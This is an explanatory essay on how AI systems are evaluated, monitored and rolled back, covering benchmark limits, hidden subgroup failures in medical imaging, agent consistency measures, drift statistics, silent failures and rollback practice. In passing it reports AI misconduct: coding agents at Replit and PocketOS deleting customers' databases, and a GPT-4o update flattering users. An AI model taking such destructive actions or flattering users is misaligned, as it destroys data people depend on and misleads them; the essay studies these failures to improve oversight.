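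In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the code and data from published research and asked them to reproduce the results. The best agents solved nearly all of the 39 tasks. They also did very well on 19 further tasks, most from fields the original set had not covered, such as physics and engineering. But with only 19 tasks, a single failure lowers the score by about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

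A company choosing between two models with clearly different scores should usually take the one with the higher score, but the score is less reliable for predicting how many errors the company will see. It also reflects the performance of the whole system the developer tested, including the software around the model. In the same study, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks when it ran inside one agent program and 51% inside another.

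### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models whose scores were almost identical. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights. They did the same with 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger model that had first trained on many more images. They then distorted the test images as a stress test, which checks behaviour under conditions that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

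The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 copy two standard deviations above the mean would get about 24.5% right, and one two standard deviations below would get about 15%. Their ordinary test scores would not usefully predict this difference, because D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores on the ordinary and distorted tests.

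This is compatible with the results of Miller and colleagues, who compared a wide range of models. D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models with the same score, so the scores differed too little to predict anything. A ten-point gap on a benchmark is informative, but a buyer shouldn't expect two models with equal scores to be interchangeable.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. They found other examples in systems closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed much alike on photographs from familiar types of camera, but varied more on a type missing from the training data. They also tested 100 language models on working out which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to, and all of them got between 96.0% and 96.5%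 right. The models differed much more in how far they associated professions with men or women, with the correlation between those associations and actual employment figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.51.

A different problem arises when a misleading clue predicts the right answer in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining with a new random seed probably wouldn't help, because the ink would still predict the diagnosis. When copies trained with different seeds behave differently, a developer can train several and keep one that passes a stress test. The developer still has to choose the right stress test, since the ResNet-50 copies that performed best under one distortion were not reliably the best under another.

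### A lung detector that recognised the treatment

An average can also hide poor performance on one group of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting signs of disease in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain.

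| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model's overall AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87. That score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Those patients had been diagnosed and treated, so they were in much less danger. The model did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Epic's sepsis alarm had a similar fault, because its score rose after doctors had already acted.

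The same researchers looked at a model for hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by these figures, more than half of the roughly 12 the model missed.

Testing subgroups separately gives imprecise results when the groups are small. The model caught 90% of subtle hip fractures, but there were only 38, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 76% to 96%. A developer who checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm, even if the model is equally good on all of them. These are fair reasons to report the average as well, and to collect more examples of the groups where errors would do the most harm.

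Someone also has to know which groups to check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods:

- A specialist lists and labels the important subgroups in advance. This misses any that the specialist didn't think of.
- A specialist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the chest drains came to light. Rare groups are easy to overlook.
- A program sorts the cases into clusters according to how the model represents them. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. The method didn't separate the subgroups well in a second collection of X-rays.

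Hospital records often help with the first method because they contain details such as age and sex. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that errors can depend on features of the image that nobody recorded. Recorded details can also suggest the wrong cause. Earlier studies had found that models for detecting collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that this difference was no longer statistically significant when researchers balanced the data so that chest drains were equally common in both sexes. A developer who had only added more X-rays of one sex might not have fixed the problem.

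The problem persists in newer models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that take both images and text, performance collapses on particular diagnoses.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also do well on every image it grades and still fail to help many patients. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's model detected the retinal disease with over 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

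For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. To protect its accuracy, it accepted only good photographs, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

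Suppose clinics photograph 1,000 patients, one image each. If the system rejects 210 images and grades the other 790 with 90% accuracy, only 711 patients, or 71%, get a correct result that day. A lower image-quality threshold would give more patients a result, but a larger share of those results would probably be wrong. A clinic needs to know both the accuracy and the share of images rejected to choose a threshold.

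Even 71% might be a large improvement on waiting ten weeks, and the researchers did see benefits. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. The study relied on observation and interviews, so it is better evidence about what went wrong than about how many patients the tool helped or harmed.

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patents between December 2018 and March 2020. The model's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, so its test performance largely carried over to real clinics. The programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist. That figure includes both patients with signs of disease or poor eyesight and patients whose images the system couldn't grade, so it doesn't show how many were referred because of ungradable images.

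### Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time

A user may want an AI agent to do the same task correctly every day. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves nine of every ten tasks and always fails the other one. Both have an average score of 90%.

Researchers use two measures to describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it. If p(t) is the chance of success on task t and there are T tasks, then:

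Pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − p(t))^k]

Pass^k = (1/T) Σ p(t)^k

Agent A's Pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. Agent B's is 0.90, the average of nine tasks that score 1 and a tenth that scores 0.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (Pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight (Pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

Agent A is better if somebody can check the answers and try again. A programmer with good automatic tests might run it eight times and keep a version that passes. Agent B is better for work that nobody checks, provided its owner knows in advance which tasks to give to a person instead. That wouldn't work with Agent A, which could fail on any task.

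The difference matters only when tasks repeat. If a user gives each agent eight different tasks, chosen independently at random, each has a 43% chance of getting all eight right.

A single run of a benchmark can't distinguish the two agents, but a tester could tell them apart by rerunning only the failed tasks. Agent B would fail them every time, while agent A would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing a given task three more times in a row.

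*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested agents whose tools failed at random, either returning error codes or responding a few seconds late. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, Pass@3 hardly changed but Pass^3 fell sharply. The gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main comparison.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

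Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. They used GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They ran each task five times and used 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | What the tests measured |
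|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, steps and cost |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up after tool faults, format changes or rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were |

To score how consistent the outcomes were, they took the share of successful runs for each task, p̂, and averaged (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the testers knew the exact probabilities, agent B would score 1 and agent A would score 0.64. With only five runs per task, agent A would average about 0.71, because a short series of runs often looks more consistent than the agent is. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside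 accuracy.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered some models' accuracy considerably. Recent models did break fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

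Most models also appeared to handle faulty tools well, which seems to conflict with *Claw-Eval*. One reason may be that Rabanser and colleagues injected faults at a rate of only 20%. Another may be that they compared average accuracy with and without faults. An agent's average could stay about the same even if its results varied more from one run to the next, so this comparison may have missed part of the damage.

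The study is limited to two benchmarks. It uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because the others contained errors such as wrong answer keys. The researchers used one agent program per benchmark, and other programs might have given different results. They argue that tests like theirs could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before it deleted SaaStr's database. That is plausible, but they didn't test Replit's agent.

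### Replies to the reliability research

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score with equal weights. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the right weights depend on the use. The objection is a good one because the combined score is itself an average, so an agent with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 on the three groups gets the same 0.80 as an agent with 0.80 on each. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the separate measures, and they left safety out of the total so that good results elsewhere couldn't hide a rare catastrophe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and uses no combined score. Testers set a minimum acceptable result for the measures before the runs begin.

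The reviewer also questioned using an AI model to judge how harmful the violations were, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. The reviewer objected, too, to having agents rate their own confidence. The researchers reply that ordinary customers have no other practical method because they can't inspect a commercial model's internal calculations. This justifies measuring self-reported confidence, but the ratings may still be useless to a customer. In the study by Nadgir and colleagues, five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. Each agent's ratings were no better than random guessing at separating its successes from its failures. A company that had people check every task with confidence below 50% would have had them check a lot of correct work.

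A more basic objection is that reliability will improve on its own as accuracy rises. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger than their reply suggests, at least for consistency. If average accuracy a is at least one half, the consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Nadgir and colleagues also found that the most accurate of their five agents was the most consistent, though five is a small sample.

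High accuracy may not be enough for an agent that works unattended. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that in high-stakes work, reliability would stop being a separate concern only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 100 mistakes a day at 99%, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that range. They concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the trend in their data continued in a straight line, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

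## How failures are detected, and why late

Tests before release can estimate how often a system will fail, but someone still has to notice the failures after release. The table follows one fault from each of the six cases until someone established that the system was at fault.

| Case | Fault began | First sign | Who noticed | Time to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alarm at Michigan | December 2018 or earlier | Poor accuracy in a check of past records | University researchers | About two and a half years |
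| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Complaints about flattery | Users | Three days |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Complaints about poor answers | Users | Up to 30 days |
| Cloudflare's bot detector | 18 November 2025, 11:05 UTC | Server errors | An automated test | About two and a half hours |
| Waymo and school buses | Mid-September 2025 | A car passing a stopped bus on 22 September | Waymo's monitoring, then the press | Up to six weeks |
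| PocketOS's coding agent | 24 April 2026 | A missing database | The customer | Almost immediate |

In four of the six cases, people outside the company that supplied the system seem to have noticed the failure before its monitoring detected it. OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about the update before launch, but its A/B test had looked good. Waymo's monitoring recorded a violation within days, but its engineers didn't find the fault until October. A media report led to a federal investigation that same month, and it's unclear which came first. Only Cloudflare's monitoring clearly detected a failure before anyone else noticed, and it detected the crash rather than the silent zero scores.

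Four out of six is not an estimate of how often this happens in general. A company that catches a fault in minutes usually fixes it without publishing anything, so late detections are overrepresented among well-known cases. Those cases also leave out failures nobody has noticed, most of which are probably silent, as *FailureAtlas* argues.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Companies often can't wait for the correct answers, so they check whether the inputs still resemble the data they used to build the model. Banks do this routinely with credit models, which predict the chance that a customer will default, usually by missing three payments in a year. A bank has to wait 12 months to find out whether a prediction was right, so in the meantime it compares its current customers with the earlier ones. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie,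 Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks make this comparison.

The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts customers into bins, such as income bands. If q is a bin's share of customers when the bank built the model and p is its share now, then:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

A bin adds nothing if its share hasn't changed and a positive amount if it has, because p − q and ln(p / q) have the same sign. In this invented example, the bank's applicants have become richer.

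| Income band | Share then (q) | Share now (p) | (p − q) ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By a widely used rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The bank would record a small change, even though the share of high-income applicants had doubled. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the limit for a significant change at 0.2, so a hospital with the same figures would investigate. Neither limit has much statistical basis. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that chance alone produces a larger PSI when the sample is small or there are many bins, but the rule of thumb uses the same limits in every case. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is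 empty in one of the two periods.

They suggest a simpler figure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. Here it is 30% + 30% + 20% = 80%, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics.

A two-sample test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same population. With large samples, this probability can be tiny even when the change doesn't matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test gives a probability of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its population had changed. The population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of the change, is only 0.0001. At banks that score millions of customers a month, a test this sensitive would raise constant alarms.

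Photographs and text don't come in ready-made bins, and even a small colour photograph consists of about 3,000 numbers. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways to summarise images before testing them. They altered two standard collections of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one category. The best method compared the classifier's probabilities for the old images with those for the new ones. The table shows how often this method detected the change.

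| New images | All changes | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

These results are old and come from simulated changes, so the percentages don't carry over to a hospital or a chatbot. A detectable change can also be harmless. In one of the study's collections, the new photographs showed objects from different angles, and the classifier recognised them just as well. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers needed correct labels for some of the most unusual images, though they needed far fewer labels than there were images.

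### When the inputs look the same

Input monitoring can't detect pure concept drift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs don't. Suppose that 50% of customers have low incomes, 30% have middle incomes and 20% have high incomes, and that these groups default at rates of 8%, 5% and 2%. If a recession doubles every rate but the income mix stays the same, overall defaults rise from 5.9% to 11.8%, while the population stability index (PSI) for income is zero.

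No statistic the bank calculates from the inputs alone would solve this, because its distribution is the same before and after the recession. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate will still go off 5% of the time. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn of a similar problem with models that predict whether customers in arrears will repay. The customers' recorded details can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for them to pay.

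Input monitoring probably would not have helped with GPT-4o or Claude either, because users were sending much the same requests as the week before, and the fault was in how the systems answered them.

The opposite error is also possible. A new lender might check the credit records of everyone in a country for a marketing campaign, which would add an enquiry to each person's file. A model that counts enquiries as a sign of risk would then rate everyone as riskier, although their finances hadn't changed. The PSI would rise, but an analyst would still have to find out why.

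### Late answers and early outputs

Even when the correct answers arrive, there may be too few to show whether a model is wrong. If a bank's model estimates an average default risk of 5% for 100 new customers, the bank should expect about five defaults. But even if the estimate is right, there is about a 13% chance of eight or more, so eight defaults after a year would be only weak evidence that the model was wrong.

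Slow decay is particularly hard for people to notice. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues trained models on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. The sepsis model declined most, and its AUROC was 0.090 lower by 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, it would miss about one more case than it had at first. A doctor is unlikely to notice one extra missed case per 100 patients, especially when the decline takes nine years. The models that predicted death and the need for a ventilator declined less, so a hospital can't assume that every model decays at the same rate.

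A company can monitor a system's outputs immediately, without knowing which ones are correct. On the day of Cloudflare's outage, a chart of bot scores from the old proxy would have shown only zeros. An alarm for Thai characters in replies to English questions might have caught one of Anthropic's bugs within hours, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Simple averages are less reliable because they can hide changes that offset each other. A bank's average predicted risk can stay the same if one change in its customers raises it and another lowers it by the same amount, so du Pisanie and colleagues advise checking each input separately too.

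### Asking a live system the same questions

A tester who sends a live system the same questions every day can rule out the questions as the cause of any change in the answers. Outsiders can do this without the company's cooperation. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 language-model services from ten providers for more than four months. They asked for a single token and its probability, which costs little and can reveal small changes that the wording of an answer would not. They reported a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

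That conclusion is about changes rather than faults, because an altered probability could come with better answers, worse ones or no difference that users would notice. The researchers had no list of real changes to check their detections against, although they asked some providers for confirmation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of the requests.

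If a model's answers vary at random, asking it a question once a day can't reliably show whether the model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the next day's version failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure. They may be right, but if the model writes a faulty function one time in ten, a pass followed by a failure will happen 9% of the time without any change. Repeating the question 20 times each day would have given much better evidence.

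*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that companies run a fixed set of tests, including tests based on past failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 would not have triggered these tests because it changed none of the three. Running the tests on a schedule as well would cover changes that nobody thought could affect quality.

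### How many answers reveal a small drop

Suppose the old version of a system succeeds on a share p₁ of requests and the new one on a share p₂. The number of requests needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For success rates of 90% and 89%:

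n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.01² ≈ 15,000

A fault that affects few users takes many more requests to detect than one that affects everyone, because it barely changes the average success rate. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it had halved a 90% success rate for those requests, the average would have fallen by only 0.36 percentage points (0.8% of 45).

| Comparison | Drop in success | Requests per version |
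|---|---|---|
| 90% against 89% | 1 point | 15,000 |
| All requests, 0.8% of them affected | 0.36 points | 110,000 |
| All requests, 16% of them affected | 7.2 points | 350 |
| Affected requests only | 45 points | 14 |

A service that receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a canary release would need 11 days to collect 110,000 requests. It would also need to know whether each one had succeeded. When the routing error peaked at 16%, a few hundred requests would have been enough to detect it.

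The formula is only approximate for samples as small as the 14 requests in the last row, so 20 would be safer. About 2,500 ordinary requests would include 20 misrouted ones. If the logs had recorded which type of server handled each request, engineers could have compared the servers and found the fault with a small fraction of the data.

But they would have to think of comparing servers. They could instead check 50 groups, divided by server, country, request length and so on, but at a 5% false-alarm rate per group they should expect two or three false alarms per round. Lowering that rate to 0.1% reduces this to one false alarm in about 20 rounds. In this example, the stricter test needs only about 29 requests per group instead of 14.

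Testing both versions on the same questions also reduces the number of questions needed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, recommends a method based on McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of the remaining questions. With 100 such questions, an equally good new version would have about a 3% chance of getting 40 or fewer right.

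Detecting a drop in accuracy of d takes about 7.84f / d² questions, where f is the share of questions whose result changes. If 10% of results change, a one-point drop takes about 7,800 questions to detect, roughly half the 15,000 above. Kübler and colleagues applied their test to a version of the Llama model that used less precise arithmetic to save memory. Its accuracy had dropped by only 0.79 points, but a result that bad would occur by chance about once in 60,000 comparisons. They report that drops as small as 0.3 points can be detected.

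However many questions there are, they must still trigger the fault, which for Claude Code's caching bug meant including an hour's pause.

### Complaints as data

Users can recognize a fault that nobody listed in advance, because they know what they wanted from the system. Their complaints can therefore reveal a problem that would not show up in an average. Suppose a product with a million users normally gets 100 complaints a day, give or take about 20. If a fault affects 10,000 users (1%) and one in 200 of them complains, the 50 extra complaints would stand out on the first day.

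Real complaints are messier than this, because some people post about a decline only because they have read that others noticed one, and a price rise can make users less forgiving of ordinary mistakes. Companies therefore have a reason to investigate where complaints come from instead of only counting them. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers but 10% of complaints came from users those servers had answered, engineers would know to check those servers. They could make this comparison without reading any conversations, which would have suited Anthropic's privacy rules.

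Complaints rarely reveal failures that the people affected can't see, such as the missed sepsis cases and the Medicare breach. Someone has to find these by checking records or logs.

### Silent failures in language-model systems

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how silent failures are found. Wu ran a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, nine of which used a language model. In eight weeks it had 22 failures during which every automatic check reported no problem. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of them, often because something looked slightly wrong, such as a shallow news digest. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but Wu counted only failures the tests had missed, so we can't tell from the study how many the tests prevented.

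In one failure, a badly encoded character caused an error, and a logging mistake put the error messages in the model's input where the news should have been. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. A reader who followed the industry might have caught this, but monitoring for errors or empty replies would not have, because the reply was fluent and arrived on time.

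The 60-day failure was in a backup. The operating system had blocked both the backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal.

Wu also examined whether the system's audit, a large set of automatic rules, could have caught the first 15 failures in advance. It would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. After Wu added rules based on the failures, the audit could block at least half of the ways each failure could recur in 13 of the 15 cases. This suggests that audits are much better at preventing repeat failures than at anticipating new kinds. But the evidence comes from one system with one operator, no independent person classified the failures, and Claude helped write both the incident reports and the paper. The 70% figure is also a rough estimate.

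*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers more organisations. Of 36 publicly documented incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Bajaj acknowledges that the sample leans towards severe cases, because many came from courts and regulators. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software rather than AI. Five of the silent incidents were failures of evaluation, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second person agreed with Bajaj's category for all 20 incidents in a sample, but didn't check which incidents were silent.

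*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) simulates a loss of output diversity that accuracy does not reveal. Pandey generated five weekly batches of 100 outputs and reduced the number of categories from 20 to 8 and then to 3, while deliberately holding accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88. The diversity score, which is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Bajaj cites this result in what appears to be an example from production and reports a 6.5-fold drop, but the drop is closer to 6.7-fold.

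The simulation therefore shows that accuracy and diversity can diverge, but not that they did so in a real system or how often they do. One proposed warning sign, Pandey's entropy score, also did poorly. It measures how evenly outputs are spread over the categories, and it was higher in week four than in week one even though the number of categories had fallen from 20 to 8. Pandey separately describes a real recommendation system that grew repetitive for a week or two before a diversity audit confirmed it, but gives no detailed figures. Bajaj discloses that Pandey was the second person to classify incidents for that paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

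### Whether more alarms would help

Monitoring can produce so many alarms that staff stop reading them. Michigan's nurses complained about this. A company that runs 200 checks a day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get about ten false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, its alarm will be one of about 300.

The company could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or one false alarm every five days. But telling 90% from 89% would then take about 32,000 requests per version instead of 15,000, so small faults would go unnoticed for longer. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold based on how much the bank would lose if the model were wrong. By the same logic, a company might wake an engineer for a possible fault in a hospital alarm but leave a slight change in a chatbot's tone for a weekly report.

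More informative alarms would also help. Wu's evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A backup provider's free quota had run out, but three programs in a row had each dropped part of the explanation. An engineer can act on "quota exhausted" in a minute, but people who keep getting vague messages learn to ignore them.

Muting alarms can hide real failures. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's system, a filter meant to limit alerts at night blocked warnings on both channels, including the one reserved for emergencies. Wu now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it is supposed to detect. One such test led to the discovery that 67 existing checks had passed every time for months without running any code.

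## How failures are reversed, and when they cannot be

Once engineers know a system is at fault, they have to stop the harm and return to something that works. The table covers one fault from each of the six cases and gives the time from diagnosis until the operator finished responding.

| Case | What the operator did | Time after diagnosis | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alarm at Michigan | Replaced version 1 with version 2 | More than three years | Cases the alarm had already missed |
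| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Changed the system prompt, then restored the late-March version | About two days | Some flattery, and advice that users had already followed |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests | Corrected the routing software | At least two weeks | Poor answers that users had already relied on |
| Cloudflare's bot detector | Restored an earlier feature file | 53 minutes | A backlog of logins, and services that needed a restart |
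| Waymo and school buses | Installed new software | At least 18 days | Further violations, at least one with another cause |
| PocketOS's coding agent | Recovered the data through its hosting company | About three days | Hours of work spent reconstructing bookings |

Cloudflare and OpenAI were quick because each had an earlier version to restore. Anthropic and Waymo corrected these faults with new software, which they then had to distribute. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September 2025, but it didn't fully reach Amazon's service until 18 September. For the other two bugs of that summer, Anthropic went back to older code between 2 and 12 September. Michigan could have switched its alerts off, as it had in April 2020, as soon as it learned how poorly they performed, but Epic had no better version to offer until 2022.

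### Limit the harm, revert, check, then investigate

A team that suspects a new release can work in this order:

1. Limit the harm by switching off a feature, sending traffic elsewhere or restricting where the system operates.
2. Revert to a known-good version.
3. Check on live traffic that the fault has gone.
4. Look for the cause.

*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains why Google's teams roll back before they deal with the cause, even though a programmer who understands a bug may be able to fix it in minutes. A programmer who writes a patch while users are seeing errors and managers are waiting is likely to make a mistake in the code, the testing or the deployment. Hilton, then a reliability engineer at Google, writes that the company has often seen hurried patches fail or make matters worse. Even when a patch works, the new version has been tested less than a normal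 release.

Operators can limit the harm from a failure before they have diagnosed it. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the full rollback. When Waymo reported its freeway fault in June 2026, it was still developing the remedy but had already restricted freeway driving, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026).

Reverting is hard because engineers have to know which change to undo. Cloudflare's engineers spent two hours on the wrong explanations. They might have ended the outage sooner by undoing recent changes one at a time, because a colleague had deployed the change to database permissions only 23 minutes before the first errors. Prince describes the network recovering by itself whenever a good file arrived, so reversing the permissions change would probably have helped within minutes. Undoing changes one at a time works less well when faults overlap. Anthropic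 had three bugs at once in August 2025, and undoing one would have left users complaining about the other two.

Cloudflare confirmed that the old feature file worked before sending it to the whole network. Such a check should cover the whole deployed system, including remote staff, as Waymo's experience shows. In January 2026, a remote worker's wrong answer sent an updated car past a stopped school bus in clear weather on a dry road, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

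The evidence for this order of work is mostly engineers' experience. Hilton gives no figures for how often patches failed compared with rollbacks, and he was writing about ordinary programs, whose faults are more likely to produce error codes than those of AI systems. For AI systems, the detailed accounts used here are companies' own reports, from 2025 and 2026, on a handful of incidents. They show that a rollback can work, but not how often one fails or whether models need a different procedure.

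### How Knight Capital's rollback made things worse

In 2012 a rollback went badly wrong at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The software was an automated trading system, and the order does not mention machine learning.

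Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. After Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but Knight didn't retest it.

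In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had formerly activated older code called Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no colleague reviewed the work.

On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg and sent orders to the market without stopping. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that triggered the fault would have risen from one in eight to all of them.

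In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million. The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss came after the rollback. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

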